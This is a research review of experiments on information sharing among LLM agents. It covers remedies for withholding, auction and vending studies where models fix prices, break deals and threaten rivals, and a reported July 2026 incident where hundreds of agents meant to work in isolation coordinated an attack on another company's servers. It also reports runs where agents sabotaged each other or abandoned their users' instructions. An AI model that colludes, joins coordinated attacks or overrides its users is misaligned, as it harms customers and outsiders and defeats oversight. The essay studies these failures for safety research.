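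The procedure raised o3's output to 62.8 tasks, less than the bonus did. The o3 agents were explicitly instructed to send what others asked for, yet they completed less than a third as many tasks as the script. This supports the view that they were reluctant to share. But the procedure didn't include a statement that they would keep a copy of what they sent, so they may still have thought that sharing information meant losing it.

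Eichhorn and colleagues note that instructions to share improve performance in some experiments but not reliably in others.

### Hiding the others' results

If agents withhold information because they want to come out ahead, hiding the scores might help. More generally, how much agents should see of each other seems to depend on their incentives. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* compared six games and found that seeing more of what others did tended to lower the group's welfare in games with free-riding or congestion, but not in games where each agent's interest broadly matched the group's. Free help falls between these cases, since an agent's own payoff is the same whether it shares or withholds.

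Yadav and colleagues removed the Revenue Board, public system messages, and the agents' memory of their own private thoughts at the same time, so any effect could come from one of these changes or a combination. An agent that no longer sees its earlier thoughts might forget a plan to hold out for a trade, but it might also forget which tasks it was working on.

The results for o3 are still informative. Its agents wrote about leverage more than any others, yet their output rose only from 34.4 to 42.0 tasks when the scoreboard and old notes were removed, with a margin of error of 12.6 on the second figure. If comparing scores had been their main reason to withhold, or if the notes had kept the idea of bargaining alive, the increase should have been larger. Agents could still have wanted to bargain without either.

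Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, from 132.0 tasks to 112.2. Yadav and colleagues suggest that strong cooperators may rely on public signs of progress. But the margins of error are 9.6 and 21.9 tasks, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. To isolate the effect of hiding scores, a designer should remove only the board and keep the notes and system messages unchanged.

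### Taking the decision away from the agent

Some remedies leave an agent less to decide. Tewolde and colleagues tested two of them. With mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party that had announced how it would act, for example by cooperating only if everyone else had also handed over their decision. With contracts, players agreed on payments to each other that depended on what they did. Groups reached 70% of the payoff from full cooperation with mediation and 80% with contracts, compared with 59% when the same players met repeatedly without either. In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them.

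*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than sanctions or a court. It reports that in its own experiments, too, preventing bad behaviour worked better than punishing it.

This approach suits free help especially well, because an agent gives up nothing by letting a program answer for it. When the system answered every request in the zero-cost experiment, the o3 agents completed 193.6 tasks, nearly twice as many as with the bonus. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents asked for too little, so they needed automatic requests instead.

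This remedy suits facts that every agent may see. If some facts are confidential, an agent or a set of access rules must still determine who receives what.

### What to test first

Payment, reputation and punishment mainly affect an agent's motives, while reminders and lists of unanswered requests mainly affect its skill. A procedure can affect both by telling the agent to share and showing it how. A designer can't determine from a low total alone which of these the agents need.

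The easiest first test is to rewrite the prompt so that it states that senders keep a copy of everything they send and shows unanswered requests where agents will notice them. If output rises sharply, paying agents to share may be unnecessary. If it doesn't, the designer can automate requests in some runs and answers in others to see which part of the exchange is failing.

The designer can leave automatic answers in place where the system can safely answer for the agents. If agents must keep the choice, the designer can next test a very small bonus, then larger ones. A model that shares readily for $1 probably needed only a reason or a reminder, while one that shares only for a larger bonus may be competing, bargaining or still misreading the rules. The designer should judge each change by completed tasks as well as messages sent, since agents can exchange many messages and complete few tasks.

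## When agents help one another at others' expense

In Yadav and colleagues' zero-cost experiment, completing a task harmed nobody, so passing on a useful fact could only raise the total. In other settings, an agent may use what it learns in ways that hurt others. Three groups can then have different interests: the agents that give and receive help, the other agents in the same system, and people outside it.

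Suppose ten agents send jobs to a server that the public also uses. Agent A, which has finished its own work, tells agent B that sending each job ten times gets it done sooner. B tries this, and the server slows down for everyone else.

| Who is affected | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 |
| Agent B | +3 |
| The eight other agents together | −4 |
| People outside together | −2 |
| Total | −3 |

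The tip leaves A's payoff unchanged and B gains 3 points, but the total falls by 3. Whether A passes it on depends on whose payoffs A cares about. Let A give B's payoff a weight w and everyone else's a weight v. If helping B also harms the others by h, A helps when

wb − vh > c.

Here c is 0, b is 3 and h is 6. An agent that gives everyone's payoff the same positive weight keeps the tip to itself. An agent that cares slightly about B and not at all about outsiders passes it on. If sending the tip had cost A 1 point, a weight of 0.1 on B's payoff would not have been enough to make A send it. A cost to the helper can therefore protect outsiders, who lose that protection when help is free.

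Agents can also overload a shared system without any tips. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents competed for space in a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Free messages might have helped those agents take turns.

### Seeing more of what others do

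In November 2026, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* tested whether groups do better when agents see more of each other's behaviour. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played one of six games for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. After each round, every agent received an anonymous summary of the group's result, such as the total in the shared pot. The researchers also added one-way links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices but not its payoffs. They added as many as 90 links, which was enough for every agent to see all the others.

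They ran each setting 12 times and measured welfare as the sum of all ten agents' payoffs, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The last column shows the rank correlation between welfare and the number of links.

| Game | Rule | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An agent can pay to try an unknown option that is worth the same to all | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
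| Guessing a sum | Ten private numbers should add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag Hunt | The hunt succeeds only if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Contributions grow fivefold and all share them equally | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Public goods with a threshold | The pot pays nothing until contributions reach 800 | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | Going out is worthwhile only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

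More information lowered welfare only in the last three games, where agents are tempted to free-ride or to crowd in. In the first three, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group. All the correlations except the Stag Hunt's were statistically significant.

In the public goods game, the welfare figures imply that agents gave about 13 of their 20 tokens per round when they saw only the pot's total, but about 6 when they saw everyone's choices. Agents tended to move towards what they had seen others do, and in this population that mostly spread low contributions.

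Copying could also spread generosity in a group that starts out generous, so the result may not hold for other models. The split between the two kinds of game is based on only three of each. Since the experimenter decided who saw what, the study doesn't measure willingness to share.

Welfare also depended on which agents could see which others. With 40 links, the worst arrangement in all three of the lower games was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, where welfare was 13–33% lower than in the best arrangement. In Song and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, cooperation survived because players met only their neighbours. Those players copied whoever was successful, whereas these agents couldn't see one another's payoffs and copied whatever behaviour was common around them.

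Exact information about other agents can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price and tried to maximise their own gain. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

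The agents lost these gains by demanding too much. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and is worth 50 to the buyer. A seller that knows this may ask for 45, and if the buyer offers only 40, the sale fails and they lose the 30 they could have shared. But in another game, where agents swapped goods, Claude Sonnet 5's result rose from 72.1% to 85.6% when it had exact figures, so the harm depends on the game and the model.

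### Sellers that can talk to each other

The groups in those auctions lost money by failing to agree, but sellers that do agree can take money from buyers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion in the usual way, as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. Collusion can be explicit, as when sellers agree on a price in private messages, or tacit, as when they only watch and match each other's prices.

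*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models from 2025 in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent had to maximise its own profit over eight rounds and could send messages. The prompt didn't suggest any use for the messages. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for signs of illegal coordination. The table gives the share of games in which a model scored 7 or more.

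| Developer | Models and their share of games |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B (57%) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (36%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32%) |
| DeepSeek | R1 (71%), V3 (26%) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%) |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (47%) |
| OpenAI | o4-mini (62%), o3 (51%), GPT-4o (23%) |
| xAI | Grok 4 (75%), Grok 3 Mini (30%), Grok 3 (19%) |

In many messages, sellers openly proposed minimum prices or told each other not to undercut, and they took turns winning. When sellers couldn't message one another, some made private arrangements with a buyer instead, which helped that pair win trades from the other agents.

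The exact rates are less reliable. One of the models under test assigned the scores, based on what agents wrote rather than whether prices rose. Some games mixed different models, so a model's rate may partly reflect the models it played with. The prompt also told agents that they were "solely" an execution algorithm and that other systems handled risk checks, which may have discouraged them from considering anyone else's interests.

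Four of these models also took part in the zero-cost experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most tasks in that experiment but have lower price-fixing rates than DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which completed fewer. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no evidence here that the models most willing to share free information are also the most willing to fix prices. The motives differ, since a selfish seller has a reason to join a cartel but none to give free help.

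### Do the prices actually rise?

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets in which sellers could exchange messages with markets in which they couldn't. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, five buyers valued it at $100, and the competitive price was $90. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. Over ten sessions of 30 rounds in each version, the average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without.

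The sellers' total profit, however, was lower with messages ($451) than without ($613). Dividing profit by the margin on each sale suggests about 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Each sale is worth $20 to the buyer and seller together, so the sellers' higher asking prices may have left both sides worse off. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both price and profit, so chance could explain either difference.

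Pressure from the chief executive had a clearer effect. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Warning sellers that a regulator was reading their messages lowered it to $86.24, but it was $96.16 when they received both messages. Even the effect of pressure may not be robust. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used the same market and the same pressure, and also let sellers message each other, but only one of its five sessions was trading above $92 after 20 rounds.

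In August 2026, Anthropic reported a simpler market in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

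Anthropic calls both results collusion, but gives neither the number of runs nor the prices. The messages are direct evidence of an agreement. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed fully. That price would be close to the wholesale price, so the size of the margin would distinguish collusion from competition.

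*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were 36% above the competitive benchmark with three sellers that valued future profits, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. Coordination also broke down when some sellers were simpler learning programs, which could not interpret the pricing patterns of the language-model agents. A market with many varied sellers may therefore be safer than one with three copies of the same model.

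### A cartel has its own social dilemma

Sellers in a cartel face a social dilemma among themselves. Each would gain by secretly charging a little less than the others, and buyers benefit when one does. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an example from a test by Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

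Remedies that make agents keep their word, such as punishment, can therefore help a cartel. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. It had also considered whether the scheme was collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules allowed it, and raised its prices for core drinks by about a third.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

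### What the July 2026 incident implies for free sharing

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on another company's servers. Their messages showed a strong inclination to help one another, even with work unrelated to their own tasks, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. In the zero-cost experiment, o3 seemed to lack this inclination.

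Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, analyses the case. OpenAI believes that one cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. If so, a habit that is useful in an authorised team carried over to an unauthorised one. Some agents also gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

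Anderson is cautious about how much to blame the group itself. Agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually receptive to bad suggestions. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse such work.

The analysis also argues that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. In an earlier case, a hacking group split a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate agents. An agent in that position could answer every request in good faith and still contribute to the harm. An agent that loses nothing by answering also has less reason to ask what the answer is for, which makes such misuse easier.

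Training agents to be less cooperative has risks too. Anderson expects that rewarding each agent for its own contribution would encourage agents to hide their work or claim too much credit, and that competitive training would encourage exploitation. Anthropic, for example, partly attributed lying and cartels in one simulated market to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. Anderson reports that these behaviours disappeared from Opus 4.8 when Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs' results suggest price-fixing only became less common.

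### Should agents share with anyone who asks?

Some researchers think developers should train AI agents to be willing to cooperate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that good outcomes can't last without cooperation in a world of many people and AI systems. Anthropic adds that making agents more intelligent or individually well behaved does not automatically lead them to coordinate, so they need environments where they can learn to do so.

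In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model were told to each rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, most runs ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. Most of these models evidently still share too little information or make too little use of what others share.

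The opposing view is that an agent should share only after considering whose interests the sharing serves. Even the truces give this view some support. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose the language through a performance contest without consulting their users, and the losers abandoned the instructions their users had given them. In many other successful runs, the agents asked a human to step in.

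This view is hard to turn into a rule. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. That would address unauthorised groups, but not the sellers in the price-fixing experiments, who used channels the experimenters had given them. Such training might also lead an agent to ignore a sound bug fix that arrived through an unapproved channel.

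An agent asked to judge each request by its effects on others may be unable to do so if it sees only one piece of a larger plan, and an agent that is too suspicious will withhold facts that would have harmed nobody. The agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM* tended to share either nearly everything or nothing, so they did not show the discretion this approach requires.

The two views overlap, since *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* also argues that cooperation lasts only while those involved accept the arrangement, and that leaving affected people without control undermines it. A cartel's customers are affected by its arrangement but have no control over it. By this argument, training agents to cooperate should include teaching them to consider people outside the conversation.

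A small change to the zero-cost experiment would measure whether agents do that. Each completed task would still earn the company $10,000, but the agents could be told that it also takes $2,000 from customers in some runs and $15,000 in others. Completing a task would then raise the combined total for the company and its customers in the first case and lower it in the second. An agent that shares with anyone who asks would send the same number of facts in both cases. An agent that gives customers' losses the same weight as the company's earnings would share freely at $2,000 and stop at $15,000. The prompt would have to leave the agents free to weigh those losses, so it could not instruct them to maximise the company's revenue.
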